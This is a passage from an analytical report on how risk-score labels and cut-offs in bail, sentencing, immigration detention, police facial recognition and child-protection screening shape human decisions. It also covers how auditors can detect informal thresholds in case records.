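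The 7.9-point jump is stronger evidence of an informal threshold than the main result. No rule required judges to treat a 6 differently from a 5, yet they did when the label changed from low to moderate. The state had set an official boundary between the two labels, and judges used it as an informal threshold for bail. They were also about equally lenient at every score in the moderate band, from 6 to 13, which fits this reading. In the low band, however, leniency fell as scores rose from 0 to 5. Albright attributes this to judges easily recognizing people with little or no criminal record, whatever the label.

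The 80 percent figure is less certain than the jump. The data from before the law cover less than three months, so the earlier estimates are noisy, but the bounds treat them as exact. The calculation also assumes that nothing else about defendants changed between 5 and 6 points, although felony records did change at the other boundary. If some such difference accounted for 4 percentage points of each gap, the share would be 3.9/5.9, or about 66 percent. The smallest possible effect of the recommendation would fall from 4.6 to about 2.9 percentage points, which would be an 18 percent increase over the rate without the recommendation.

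In a separate check, Albright looked at people arrested for misdemeanors who had no risk points. A judge learns next to nothing from hearing that such a person is low risk. Judges were already lenient in 66 percent of these cases before the law, which raised the rate by about 15 percentage points. Better information about risk doesn't easily explain that increase.

### Why advice changes decisions without new information

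Albright's explanation is that a recommendation reduces the blame a judge can expect if a decision turns out badly. Her model can be put as a comparison of two costs. Let *p* be the chance that a defendant released without money bail misses court or commits an offense, and *m* the blame the judge would then face. Let *q* be the chance that a defendant who has to post money stays in jail, and *d* the cost to the judge's reputation if he does. The judge requires money when *p* × *m* is greater than *q* × *d*, that is, when:

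*p* > *q* × *d* / *m*

If *q* is 0.5, *d* is 4 and *m* is 10, the judge requires money from anyone with a risk above 20 percent. Suppose a recommendation of leniency lets her blame the legislature when something goes wrong, and *m* falls to 8. Her cut-off rises to 25 percent. Her estimate of each defendant's risk hasn't changed, but she no longer requires money from those between 20 and 25 percent.

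The model assumes that a judge who requires money bail faces no blame if the defendant gets out and then commits an offense, because her caution looks justified. But she risks criticism if he stays in jail, since nobody can check whether that was necessary. Albright cites New York City as an example of judges using a rule to deflect blame. Judges there reportedly said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to.

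Her results fit this account better than the idea that a recommendation merely passes on a prediction, but they don't isolate blame as the cause. Judges who departed from the recommendation had to state a reason, and even a small chore can change what people do when they decide a case in a few minutes. Judges could also see from the law what the legislature wanted, and some may have complied out of respect for the legislature. Any of these causes would make leniency more common at every score under 14.

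Sentencing recommendations had a similar effect before risk tools were common. Many states gave judges tables of recommended sentences, and the people who filled them in sometimes made mistakes. Bushway, Owens and Piehl used those mistakes in a 2012 study and, as Albright recounts, found that recommendations that were too high or too low by accident changed the sentences defendants received. The mistakes had nothing to do with the crime or the defendant, so the recommendations themselves must have influenced the judges.

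### A tick on the cover sheet

Virginia based its risk-score cut-off on the need to free prison beds. In 1994 the state lengthened sentences for violent crime and, to make room, set a goal of diverting 25 percent of nonviolent offenders from jail or prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, describe how the state's sentencing commission built a points-based risk tool for this purpose. The commission set the cut-off so that the 25 percent of defendants with the lowest scores fell below it. In 2004, two years after the statewide launch, it raised the cut-off by three points, so the tool recommended diversion for some defendants whose scores would previously have been too high.

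If a defendant scored below the cut-off, the cover page of the judge's worksheets had a tick in a box labeled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment". The exact score appeared on a later page as a number of points, with no probability of reoffending. The cut-off was an official threshold, because without the tick, a judge who gave probation to someone whose guidelines called for prison had to justify the sentence in writing.

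Stevenson and Doleac used a regression discontinuity, which compares cases just above and just below a score. Nonviolent defendants just below the cut-off were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. But fewer than half of the defendants with a tick recommending diversion were actually diverted, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time. Stevenson and Doleac also note that prosecutors shaped many of these sentences through plea bargains, so the effect may partly reflect what prosecutors offered.

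A separate tool for sex offenses had three cut-offs, which raised the top of the recommended sentence range by 50, 100 or 300 percent. Defendants just above a cut-off were 6 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated than those just below, and their sentences were 34 percent longer. The tool could only raise the recommended maximum, yet average sentences for rape fell after its introduction. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score may have served as a "political shield" for judges who wanted to be lenient. If so, judges were treating an empty box as a low-risk label, although the commission had not given it that meaning.

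For nonviolent offenders, the overall rate of incarceration hardly changed, because judges sent fewer low-scoring people to prison and more high-scoring ones. A study that looked only at the average would have missed the jump at the cut-off. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) reports that Imai and colleagues analyzed a randomized trial of the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used bail tool, and found that giving judges the assessment had little overall effect on their decisions. The small overall effect doesn't rule out a jump at a particular score, but it counts against the assumption that judges will follow any number they are shown.

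### COMPAS in Broward County

Broward County, Florida, screens nearly everyone arrested there with COMPAS. According to Jabri's *Predictive Power at What Cost?* (2019), the software converts a raw score into a decile from 1 to 10, then labels 1 to 4 "low," 5 to 7 "medium," and 8 to 10 "high." A very small difference in the raw score can therefore move a defendant from 4 to 5, and so from "low" to "medium."

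Bo Cowgill of Columbia Business School studied COMPAS in Broward in 2018, also with regression discontinuities. Albright cites his work as showing that a change of label affects criminal proceedings, but she doesn't give the size of the effect. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), Cowgill also found that judges sometimes use the scores to guide bail, and that longer "bailtime" influences defendants' later outcomes, including whether they reoffend. A label could therefore alter the outcome that the score predicts, and a later check of the tool's accuracy would partly measure the label's effect.

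These lines carried labels, so Cowgill's result supports the same conclusion as Kentucky's 5/6 boundary. Researchers could also use COMPAS to test for unlabeled lines, because the label stays the same at seven of the nine steps between deciles. If judges became markedly stricter between COMPAS scores of 5 and 6, which are both "medium", they would probably be using a line of their own.

In *Algorithms in Judges' Hands*, Bahl, Topaz and colleagues studied a later stage in the same county, when judges decide whether a sentence includes confinement. They modeled the decision with a *directed acyclic graph*, a diagram of which factors influence which others, and compared more than ten thousand court records from before and after the county adopted COMPAS. People whom COMPAS rated low risk were much less likely to be confined than comparable people had been before, and people it rated high risk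 were much more likely. Confinement became less common for both Black and white defendants, but the gap between them widened because their scores differed.

This is evidence that the scores influenced sentences, but weaker evidence that the labels turned the scale into a line. The comparison is between whole bands and earlier defendants, and judges who became a little stricter with each decile would have produced much the same pattern. It also relies on the diagram being right. If other changes in the county's courts affected low- and high-risk defendants differently over those years, their effects could appear to come from COMPAS.

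### When the software stopped recommending release

ICE, the agency that uses ELITE, has also relied since 2012 on software that recommends whether to detain people after their arrest. Until June 2017, the software could recommend detention, release or referral to a supervisor. On June 5, ICE removed the option to recommend release. It also changed the software to refer cases to a supervisor two-thirds less often, and the software then recommended detention in more than nine out of ten cases.

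*Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) compared decisions made shortly before and after the software began recommending detention for many more people. Releases, including releases on bond, fell from about 10 percent of decisions to about 5 percent. Officers became only slightly more likely to override a detention recommendation, and supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who ordered a release.

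Before the change, the officers overrode recommendations to release well over half the time but almost never overrode recommendations to detain. Hausman reports that Virginia's judges, by contrast, overrode 27 percent of recommendations against diversion. He suggests that the difference may arise because officers, unlike judges, answer to supervisors. Kentucky's figure of 30 to 40 percent may therefore be a poor guide to how strongly recommendations influence officials lower in a hierarchy.

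Hausman's study can't isolate the effect of the recommendation, because ICE changed how it scored flight risk at the same time. Officers may have released fewer people partly because the scores looked worse. The study does show that a change to the software worked as a change of policy. Evans and Koulish, the first outsiders to get access to the algorithm, argue in *Manipulating Risk* (2020) that its recommendations had long followed political preferences rather than risk. An officer who read "detain" as a finding about the person in front of him would have been mistaken about its source.

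### Lines that staff choose for themselves

The court studies that measured a jump at a known score can be sorted by what changed there.

| Boundary | What changed at the line | Kind of line | Difference in decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky, 5/6, before the law | Label | Labeled, no rule attached | 7.9 points |
| Kentucky, 13/14, before the law | Label, felony records | Labeled, no rule attached | 6.5 points |
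| Kentucky, 13/14, after the law | Label, felony records, recommendation | Official | 12.7 points |
| Virginia, nonviolent offenses | Recommendation, paperwork | Official | 6 points |
| Virginia, sex offenses | Top of the sentence range | Official | 6 points |

The figures come from different decisions, so they are not directly comparable. Within Kentucky, they show that a label can change decisions by itself and that a recommendation adds to the effect. In both findings, someone other than the judge had set the cut-offs. Kentucky's judges could not have chosen their own cut-off on the 24-point scale because they never heard the score.

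There is much less evidence that officials settle on a cut-off when they see a score without a label or recommendation. Researchers saw no agreed cut-off among the Douglas County child welfare teams, and the "like 10 percent" remark came from a single ICE officer. Volunteers in the colored-dot experiment did develop cut-offs, but they had instant feedback, which few officials get.

Some of this difference probably arises because such lines are hard to find. A researcher studying Kentucky knows to look between 13 and 14. But if five screeners in one office privately start to worry at 12, 14, 15, 17 and 18, investigations will become gradually more common in the office's combined records as scores rise, with no large jump.

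## How workload, blame and targets create informal thresholds

Screeners in one office may start with different private cut-offs, but they share a backlog and managers, and any of them may have to explain why she ignored a high score. These pressures can push the whole office toward one number. They also affect official thresholds, where someone usually records why the number changed. The best-documented case involves an official threshold.

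### The fiftieth case

Suppose a child protection team can investigate 50 reports a week and starts with the highest scores. In a normal week it receives 200 reports, ten at each score from 1 to 20. The team investigates every report that scores 16 or higher and then runs out of time. Nobody chose 16, but after a few weeks like this staff may well start calling it "the cut-off".

| Reports in the week | Reports at each score | Lowest score investigated |
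|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 11 |
| 200 | 10 | 16 |
| 400 | 20 | 18 (half of them) |

When volume doubles from 200 to 400, the line moves from 16 to 18. In general, if *N* reports arrive, the team has time for *K*, and *G*(*s*) is the share of reports that score *s* or higher, the line falls at the score where:

*N* × *G*(*s*) = *K*

A child with a score of 17 gets a visit in a normal week but not in a busy one, although the danger is the same in both. The team has to choose ten of the twenty reports that score 18, and it may take the ones that came in first.

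A threshold that moves with the workload can still be sensible. If a score of 16 stands for a 20 percent risk, visiting only cases that score at least 16 treats a missed case as four times as bad as a needless visit. If 18 stands for 27 percent, raising the threshold to 18 lowers that ratio to 2.7. The team still cares as much about missed children, but a needless visit now does more harm because it takes the place of another visit.

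A cut-off is harder to defend if it stays the same after the workload changes. If volume falls back to 200 reports a week and staff keep using 18 as the cut-off, they investigate 30 reports and leave 20 places empty. A colleague who learned "18" during the busy months may not know that it came from a backlog. If staff instead keep using 16 when volume doubles, they accept 100 reports for 50 places, and the backlog grows by 50 every week.

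Virginia set its sentencing cut-off to free prison beds, making it a documented, official example of a threshold based on capacity. The evidence for informal thresholds of this kind is weaker. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes a large county in the western United States where child protection teams have one hour to discuss up to four reports. On busy days, the supervisor who leads the team decides any leftover reports alone before the day ends. A supervisor in that position would have good reason to rely on a score, but the study doesn't compare busy days with quiet ones, so the idea that backlogs create informal cut-offs is an inference, mostly from arithmetic.

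### A stricter setting that lasted a few weeks

In 2024 the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates UK police forces, raised the minimum similarity score for facial recognition searches of the national collection of custody photographs. The council wanted to narrow the gaps between groups that the National Physical Laboratory had found in the software's wrong matches, and the higher minimum greatly narrowed those gaps. It also reduced the share of searches that returned a potential match from 56 to 14 percent, according to council documents reported in Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic" returned "results of limited benefit", and the council reversed the change the following month.

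Accounts of the dates differ slightly. Wilding and Boffey write that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. Biometric Update, summarizing the later inspection by HMICFRS, reports that the council told chief constables about the new setting in November and lowered it again before the end of that month. In both accounts, the stricter setting lasted only weeks, and the council lowered it because forces complained. The threshold was official, and the council's own papers document the pressure to lower it.

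The forces complained that they were getting fewer "investigative leads". The number of leads is a weak measure because a search that returns only strangers still produces a potential match. The table below applies error rates from the National Physical Laboratory's test to 10,000 invented searches, 1,000 of them for people who are in the collection.

| Minimum score | Searches that find the right person | Searches for people not in the collection that return a wrong face | Total with a potential match |
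|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 919 | 0 | 919 |
| 0.80 | 990 | 243 | 1,233 |
| 0.75 | 995 | 1,179 | 2,174 |
| 0.70 | 998 | about 3,000 | about 4,000 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.70 more than quadruples the number of searches that return a potential match, but raises the number that find the right person by about 9 percent. A manager who judged the system by the number of leads it produced would choose the lowest threshold in the table, even though almost all of the extra leads are wrong.

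The real change was also about fourfold, from 14 to 56 percent, but the published figures don't show how many of the extra matches were right. If the higher setting returned no wrong faces, and the software performed on police images as it did in the laboratory, finding 92 percent of the people in the database at the higher setting and 99 percent at the lower, then about 15 percent of searches were for people in the database. Under these assumptions, of every 100 searches at the lower setting, 15 found the right person and 41 returned only wrong faces. At the higher setting, the police would have missed one of those correct matches and avoided the 41 useless results.

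But police images are often much worse than the laboratory's, and a strict threshold may then lose many more correct matches. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports results for a different product, the live facial recognition software that Essex Police uses. In the laboratory's evaluation, the software found 89 percent of the people it should have found. In a trial with paid actors, at the threshold the force uses, it found 50.7 percent.

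Suppose the national system found 40 percent of the people in the database at the higher setting and 80 percent at the lower. Given the same published figures, 35 percent of searches would be for people in the database. At the lower setting, 28 of every 100 searches would find the right person and 28 would return only wrong faces. At the higher setting, the police would have lost 14 correct matches per 100 searches, half of what they had been getting. In that case the forces had a serious reason to complain. The council could find out which account is closer to the truth by running old searches with known outcomes at both settings.

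A reasonable argument for a low minimum score is that an operator can reject a wrong face but can't consider a right one that the software never displayed. The argument depends on how well operators reject wrong faces and how many they have to look at. Police make about 300,000 of these searches a year. If 56 percent returned a potential match, somebody would have to check the results of about 168,000 searches, compared with 42,000 at 14 percent.

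An investigator notices when a search returns nothing, but a person in the database may never learn that the software wrongly returned their face. According to the council's documents, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches as of November 2025. Biometric Update reports that the inspectors could not establish with certainty whether the bias had contributed to any. The number of people police have questioned after a wrong match is unknown.

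Officials above the forces also wanted more searches. HMICFRS had earlier urged police to increase them from around 250,000 in 2024. The Home Office states that the government commissioned the laboratory's testing alongside work to "significantly increase" facial recognition searching. Neither was a target for the number of matches. But a force that has to show it is using the tool more will struggle to do so if six out of seven searches return no matches, as they did under the stricter setting.

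Outsiders had little chance to object to the reversal. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, learned of the bias only in late November 2025, about a year later. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney said it was disappointing that nobody had told the office earlier, given its regular contact with the Home Office and police. The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey the current setting.

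The Home Office expected its new algorithm to be operating in 2026, but Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight* reports that the government now plans to make it available to police in 2027. Until then, forces depend on the old software and the people who check its results.

An investigator who sets her own threshold faces the same incentive on a smaller scale. If she follows up only matches above 0.90 and three searches in a row produce no leads, she may start to look at matches of 0.80. No committee would record her reasons, and she might never learn of the laboratory's finding about wrong faces.

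### Essex and the figure of 0.6

Whoever installs a system has to set its threshold, usually before there are local results to base it on. The easiest choice is a number someone has already approved. Essex Police wrote in an assessment of its live facial recognition that it would set the threshold "at 0.6 or above" to get similar rates of wrong matches across groups. According to Biometric Update, Big Brother Watch pointed out that this figure came from the laboratory's tests of NEC's software, not the Corsight software that Essex uses.

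Essex in fact operated at 55 on Corsight's scale, a setting at which the laboratory later found no significant differences between groups. The borrowed figure may therefore have done no harm, but that was luck, since a test of NEC's software could not have shown it in advance. The case shows how easily people can keep relying on a number after the test that justified it no longer applies. It is documented, but it again concerns an official setting.

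### A score that only morning teams could see

The county that Haim and Vaithianathan studied gave its child protection teams a scoring tool on December 16, 2021. The tool predicts the same outcome as Douglas County's, on the same scale from 1 to 20, and also displays one of five bands, from "very low" in green to "very high" in red. The county told supervisors to treat the score as one more piece of information and otherwise run their meetings as before.

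Because of a technical fault in the county's case system, the score was available in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. Staff signed up for meetings several times a month, according to their own schedules. This was close to a natural experiment in which the same office handled some reports with a score and some without.

A team could close a report, send it for an informal assessment, or order a formal investigation. The table shows the share that teams sent for either kind of follow-up. The figures are Haim and Vaithianathan's estimates from about 22,800 observations, each one child in one report, and are not adjusted for other differences between the reports.

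| Risk band | Followed up, no score available | Followed up, score available | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 45.8% | 40.0% | −5.8 points |
| Low | 51.6% | 46.6% | −5.0 points |
| Medium | 54.8% | 50.0% | −4.8 points |
| High | 48.0% | 49.8% | +1.8 points |
| Very high | 34.3% | 35.4% | +1.1 points |

With the score available, teams followed up somewhat fewer reports in the lower three bands and about as many in the upper two. Medium and high reports then had almost the same chance of follow-up, and very high reports had the lowest. This pattern in the table does not resemble a general rule of following up "high" reports and closing the rest. Staff may have had good reasons for following up very high reports less often, because a family with a very high score often has a long history and may already have an open case, so a new report adds less. When Haim and Vaithianathan accounted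 for open cases, the type of allegation and who had made the report, the shortfall for very high scores shrank from about 11 points to about 6.

The paper concludes that the tool had modest effects, limited to lower-risk reports. But by its own estimates, the share of high-band reports that were formally investigated rose from about 19 to about 24 percent when the score was available.

The study is weaker evidence than its size suggests. The full dataset has about 130,000 observations, but the regressions use either 22,800 or 6,845 of them. Haim and Vaithianathan call the design difference-in-differences, the method Albright used in Kentucky, but they also write that unreliable timestamps ruled out such a design. They couldn't tell morning from afternoon meetings before the launch, so they couldn't measure how the difference between the two changed afterward.

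That earlier gap could matter a good deal. After the launch, morning teams followed up 48 percent of reports and afternoon teams 37 percent, although the average score was 11 in both. These figures alone don't show that the tool made teams stricter, because the two groups handled different reports. For example, fewer of the morning reports came from medical staff. The regressions are meant to adjust for such differences, but if morning teams were already stricter before 2021 for reasons that nobody recorded, the estimates could be wrong in size and perhaps in direction.

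### From orange to red

The county had deliberately attached no action to any of the bands. Haim and Vaithianathan thought staff might still read a change of color as advice, so they compared reports just above and just below each of the four boundaries (0.25, 0.40, 0.55 and 0.73 on the model's raw scale).

The study found no effect at most of the boundaries. At the last one, where orange turns to red and "high" to "very high", teams became more likely to follow up a report and to order a formal investigation. This suggests that a line the designers drew for display became an informal threshold. No written rule required staff to treat red differently. The threshold is inferred from their decisions, because the study has no interviews in which staff said they used one.

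The finding is plausible but fragile. The comparison uses reports up to 0.10 on either side of a boundary, but the middle bands are only 0.15 and 0.18 wide, so some of these reports are not especially close to the boundary. Haim and Vaithianathan had too few cases for a much narrower comparison. They also looked at four boundaries and more than one kind of decision, which makes it more likely that at least one jump would appear by chance. Crossing from "very low" to "low" made a follow-up less likely, the opposite of the expected effect. If that jump is noise, the one at the red boundary might be too.

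A staff member could easily mistake the raw scale for a probability and think the red band starts at a 73 percent chance of removal. About 17 percent of the observations after the launch were in the red band. If each had at least a 73 percent chance of removal, more than 12 percent of all the children should have been removed. The county's records show about 2 percent, so most children in the red band stay at home. Removals after the records ended are unlikely to close the gap between 2 and 12 percent.

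Fear of blame could produce a jump at red even if staff fully understood this. If a child is seriously harmed after a team closes a report, the record will show the score and its color, and closing a red report is harder to explain than closing an orange one. In an invented example, a caseworker thinks the chance of serious harm is 2.0 percent just below the red line and 2.1 percent just above it. She expects 5 units of blame if harm follows a closed orange report and 10 if it follows a closed red one, and she counts the burden of a needless follow-up as 0.15 units.

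Orange: 0.020 × 5 = 0.10, which is less than 0.15, so she closes the report

Red: 0.021 × 10 = 0.21, which is more than 0.15, so she follows it up

The risk hardly changes between the two reports, but the expected blame doubles because a later inquiry can cite the color. A judge who declines to follow a recommendation is in a similar position, although here nobody has made a recommendation.

Haim and Vaithianathan note that a wrongly closed report can lead to a child's death, bad publicity and political pressure, so agencies might be expected to over-investigate. They didn't ask staff about blame, and they suggest instead that screeners may read the bands as recommendations. Fear of blame would produce the same jump. An agency could test for it by hiding the color from later reviewers and telling staff it had done so. The jump should then shrink if it comes from fear of blame.

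### More use, less effect

The effects on screening were strongest in the first months and then weakened, even though teams consulted the score more often over the same period. If staff had simply come to treat the score as a rule over time, we would expect its influence to have grown as they got used to the tool.

Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that staff may have absorbed the tool's predictions or learned to disregard them, and that the tool may have become less accurate after the pandemic. The first two explanations have very different implications for informal thresholds, but comparing mornings with afternoons can't easily separate them, because the same people may work in both.

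Suppose that in the first months, teams follow up 47 percent of low-risk reports in the morning, when they see the score, and 52 percent in the afternoon, when they don't. A year later, the two rates are the same. Staff may have stopped caring about the score, so that both rates are 52 percent. Or they may have learned from the tool which family histories go with low scores and started applying this in the afternoon too, so that both rates are 47 percent. In the second case, the tool's influence has spread to decisions made without it, but comparing mornings with afternoons shows no effect.

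Haim and Vaithianathan doubt that staff could have learned this much from a few meetings a month. They also saw no substantial change in the county's overall rates after the launch, which fits somewhat better with staff having come to ignore the score. But a shift of two or three points would be easy to miss, so staff may still have learned something.

They describe a dilemma for agencies. A score that staff are free to ignore may make no difference, while one that reliably changes decisions may need a rule behind it. They suggest that an agency could make follow-up the default for every "high" or "very high" report, with teams giving a reason for any exception. That would turn the boundary between medium and high, where they found no jump, into an official threshold.

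Such a rule would also bring back the capacity problem. The two top bands held about 35 percent of the county's observations after the launch. If the county's teams followed the new rule 66 percent of the time, as Allegheny County's staff did with mandatory reports, and treated other reports as before, total follow-ups would rise by roughly a fifth. Caseworkers without time for the extra families would have to choose among them, and could use the displayed score to do so.

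### Screeners who started with the tool

An office's informal threshold also depends on who works there. In *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cheng and Chouldechova (2022) studied 76 screeners on the Allegheny County hotline, who handled 28,736 reports between December 2016 and December 2019. They classified 11 screeners as senior, meaning they had handled at least 300 reports both before and after the tool's launch, and 16 as junior, meaning they had started after the launch and handled at least 300. Most of the other 49 were temporary.

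Each extra point of score was associated with a rise in the chance of an investigation of about 0.8 percentage points for senior screeners and 1.1 for junior screeners, after controlling for the family's characteristics, the allegations, the month and the supervisor. Between a score of 1 and a score of 20, the chance rose by about 15 percentage points for senior screeners and 21 for junior ones.

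Junior screeners also investigated less often than senior colleagues at every score. By the study's estimates, the gap was about 10 percentage points for reports with a score of 1 and about 4 for reports with a score of 20. Part of the gap may come from how calls were assigned. Average scores were similar across the groups, but supervisors told Cheng and Chouldechova that they sometimes gave more complex cases to experienced staff.

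Temporary staff had the least regular practice, yet they followed the score no more closely than senior screeners did, and significantly less closely than junior screeners did. This makes it doubtful that people rely on the score because they are inexperienced. Unlike both other groups, junior screeners used the tool regularly but had not regularly done the job before it existed. People may follow a score more closely when they learn to judge cases with the score already on the screen.

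If so, staff turnover could slowly make an office more dependent on its tool, although the change in Allegheny would be small. Senior screeners handled about 41 percent of the reports, junior ones 34 percent and temporary ones 25 percent. The average across the three groups, weighted by those shares, was a rise of about 0.87 percentage points for each extra point of score. If junior screeners replaced every senior one and behaved like the existing juniors, the average would be about 0.99.

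Staff can follow a score more closely without using a cut-off. Cheng and Chouldechova found that investigation rates rose in roughly a straight line with scores. They also report that above the county's official threshold for mandatory investigations, the exact score no longer had a significant association with the decision. This is weak evidence that staff treated all mandatory cases alike, because the estimate rests on only 1,494 reports. The estimate was larger than the one below the threshold, at 2.3 points per step compared with 0.9, and its 95 percent interval runs from about −0.3 to 4.8.

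Junior screeners followed the score more closely but were no worse at catching its mistakes. During the fault that De-Arteaga and colleagues studied, screeners were more likely to investigate a report without the mandatory mark when its displayed score was too low than when the same score was correct. The difference was about 14 percentage points for senior screeners, 15 for junior screeners and 14 for temporary ones. Staff who had never done the job without the tool could evidently still tell from a family's history that the score didn't fit.

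The county's later records also give reason to doubt that a score's influence naturally fades. Among reports about Black and white children, one extra point of score was associated with a rise of about 1.2 percentage points in the chance of an investigation during the faulty period, after allowing for the errors. After the county repaired the fault in February 2019, the figure was 1.9 for the rest of the year. Staff may have come to rely on the tool more. But a corrected score also agrees better with the records staff read for themselves, so their decisions could have moved closer to it even if they gave it no more weight than before.

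## Finding an informal threshold in case records and measuring its cost

The Allegheny screeners whose decisions moved closer to the score may have given it more weight across the whole scale, or some of them may have started to use a cut-off. An auditor can often tell which from case records by plotting the share of cases that staff acted on at each score and looking for a jump without a matching jump in the underlying risk. Other factors can also create or hide such a jump. Even a real informal threshold may be in a sensible place, so the auditor also needs to estimate how much harm it does.

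### What the records must contain

In a hypothetical child protection office, screeners see a score from 1 to 10 for each report and decide whether to investigate. The screen shows the score without labels or colors, and the office has no written rule about it. The auditor needs these records for each report.

| Record | Why she needs it |
|---|---|
| Score as displayed | Staff can only respond to the number they saw |
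| Time the screener opened the score | A score opened after the decision can't have influenced it |
| Decision and its date | To calculate the share investigated and follow it over time |
| Name or code of the screener | To look for individual cut-offs |
| Model version, labels and rules in force | To separate official lines from informal ones |
| Later outcome | To check whether the risk jumps too |

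An agency can easily lose the displayed score because it may assume that it can run the model again. During the fault in Allegheny's tool, some scores on the screen were wrong, and De-Arteaga and colleagues could not reproduce the fault for earlier reports. Even without a fault, the model may give a different score if staff later identify a different person as the perpetrator, because its inputs change.

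The auditor should leave out reports on which the screener had no choice. De-Arteaga and colleagues removed the 19 percent of reports that the law required the county to investigate, then 19 percent of the remainder, which belonged to open investigations. The auditor should also count each report once, rather than each child, because a screener makes one decision per report. That study's data had 27,575 records of children but only 11,802 reports, so counting every child separately could make the standard errors about a third too small.

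### A jump between 6 and 7

The office has 400 reports at each score. Assume for now that the auditor knows, for every report, whether the child was in danger.

| Score | Reports | Investigated | Child in danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 400 | 34% | 25% |
| 6 | 400 | 37% | 30% |
| 7 | 400 | 71% | 35% |
| 8 | 400 | 74% | 40% |

The risk rises by 5 percentage points at every step. The share investigated rises by 3 points from 5 to 6, by 34 points from 6 to 7, and by 3 points from 7 to 8. The standard error of the middle step is:

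√( 0.37 × 0.63 / 400 + 0.71 × 0.29 / 400 ) = 0.033, or 3.3 points

The 95 percent interval therefore runs from about 27.5 to 40.5 points, so chance is a very poor explanation for the jump.

Some of the 34 points would have appeared without a threshold, because screeners investigate slightly more often as scores rise. A regression discontinuity removes this part. The auditor fits one line to the investigation rates below the suspected threshold and another to those above it, extends both to the boundary, and measures the gap. At a score of 6.5, the lower line is at 38.5 percent and the upper line is at 69.5 percent, a gap of 31 points with a standard error of about 5.2.

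Researchers normally use the method when they know the cut-off and want to measure the effect of something that starts there. *Designing Discontinuities* (2023) gives the conditions that nobody can choose which side of the cut-off a case falls on and that nothing else about the cases changes abruptly there. To check the second condition, the auditor should also plot the children's ages, the allegations and the family histories by score. If 10 percent of reports scored 6 were about babies and 40 percent of those scored 7 were, screeners might be responding to the children's ages rather than the score.

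She can also score reports from before the tool was introduced, as De-Arteaga and colleagues did for Allegheny. If investigations already jumped between 6 and 7 when nobody could see a score, the display didn't cause the jump.

An experiment would give stronger evidence. In the admissions study *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, researchers randomly chose which of two models' scores officers at a selective college saw for each applicant. Admission rates rose with the displayed score, and the relationship was similar for both models. A researcher using this design to look for a threshold at 7 could take the applicants who scored 6 on one model and 7 on the other, and compare those shown with a 6 to those shown with a 7. The two groups would be similar on average, so a large difference in their admission rates would come from the displayed score.

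### Searching for an unknown line

The auditor measured the step from 6 to 7 because it was the largest on the plot. A scale from 1 to 10 has nine steps. Even if none contained a real jump, testing each at the usual 5 percent level would give at least one false alarm about 37 percent of the time (1 − 0.95⁹, treating the tests as independent). A simple correction is to divide the 5 percent by nine, so that a step has to be about 2.8 standard errors larger than expected, instead of 1.96. The 31-point gap is almost six standard errors, so it passes easily.

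Card, Mas and Rothstein had the same problem with American neighborhoods in *Tipping and the Dynamics of Segregation* (2008). They wanted to know whether white residents start to leave suddenly once the minority share passes some point, which could differ from city to city. One of their methods tried every possible point up to a 50 percent share and kept the one that best fitted the data. This kind of search always finds a point, even when the data contain no jump. It found one for Pittsburgh in the 1980s, although the data there followed a smooth V.

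If researchers use the same data to find the threshold and measure the jump, ordinary tests produce too many false positives, because the search picks the place where chance made the gap look large. Card and colleagues searched a random two-thirds of the neighborhoods in each city and measured the jump on the remaining third. In the invented office, this leaves 133 reports at each score. The standard error grows to 5.7 points, but a 34-point jump is still about six times that. The usual alternative is to keep all the data, simulate many sets of records from a smooth curve, and see how large the biggest apparent jump in each set tends to be.

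*Bayesian regression discontinuity design with unknown cutoff* (2024) describes a method that estimates where the threshold is and gives a range for that estimate. In one result, the estimate is 355 and the range is 354 to 358. But the method assumes that the chance of treatment jumps by at least some minimum amount at the threshold, so the auditor would first have to establish that a threshold exists.

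### Scores that pile up beside the line

An informal threshold can affect the scores as well as the decisions. Suppose screeners enter some of the model's inputs themselves and know that colleagues investigate reports that score 7 or higher. A worried screener might answer a doubtful question in whichever way raises the score to 7, and a busy one might answer it in whichever way keeps the score below 7. The records would then show too many reports on one side of the threshold.

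*Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2021) reviews the tests for this kind of bunching. McCrary's 2008 test, the best known, checks whether the density of scores is continuous at the cut-off. With whole-number scores, counting the cases on each side and using a binomial test is easier. The invented office has 400 reports at 6 and 400 at 7, so it shows no sign of bunching. If it had 460 and 340, and each report had an even chance of either score, the standard deviation would be √(800 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 14 reports. The excess of 60 would be more than four standard deviations.

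The assumption of an even chance between 6 and 7 may not hold, because high scores are rarer than low ones on many scales. The auditor should therefore compare the drop between 6 and 7 with the drops elsewhere. *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2023) gives an example about students on academic probation, in which 208 students had one of the two scores nearest the cut-off and 67 had the other. It reports a density test with a *p*-value below 10 percent and describes this as a possible imbalance.

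The newest tests need different kinds of scores. *Testing Density Discontinuity Using Spacings* (2026) uses the distances between neighboring scores, which are shorter where there are more cases. This could work for a model's raw output, which has many decimals, but not for a scale from 1 to 10, where most of the distances are zero. *Manipulation testing based on Benford's Law for discrete scores* (2026) is for discrete scores, and notes that assuming a continuous score is sometimes inadequate.

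A lack of bunching doesn't rule out an informal threshold. In Douglas County, the tool calculated its score from existing records, so screeners had nothing to adjust.

### Labels and short scales

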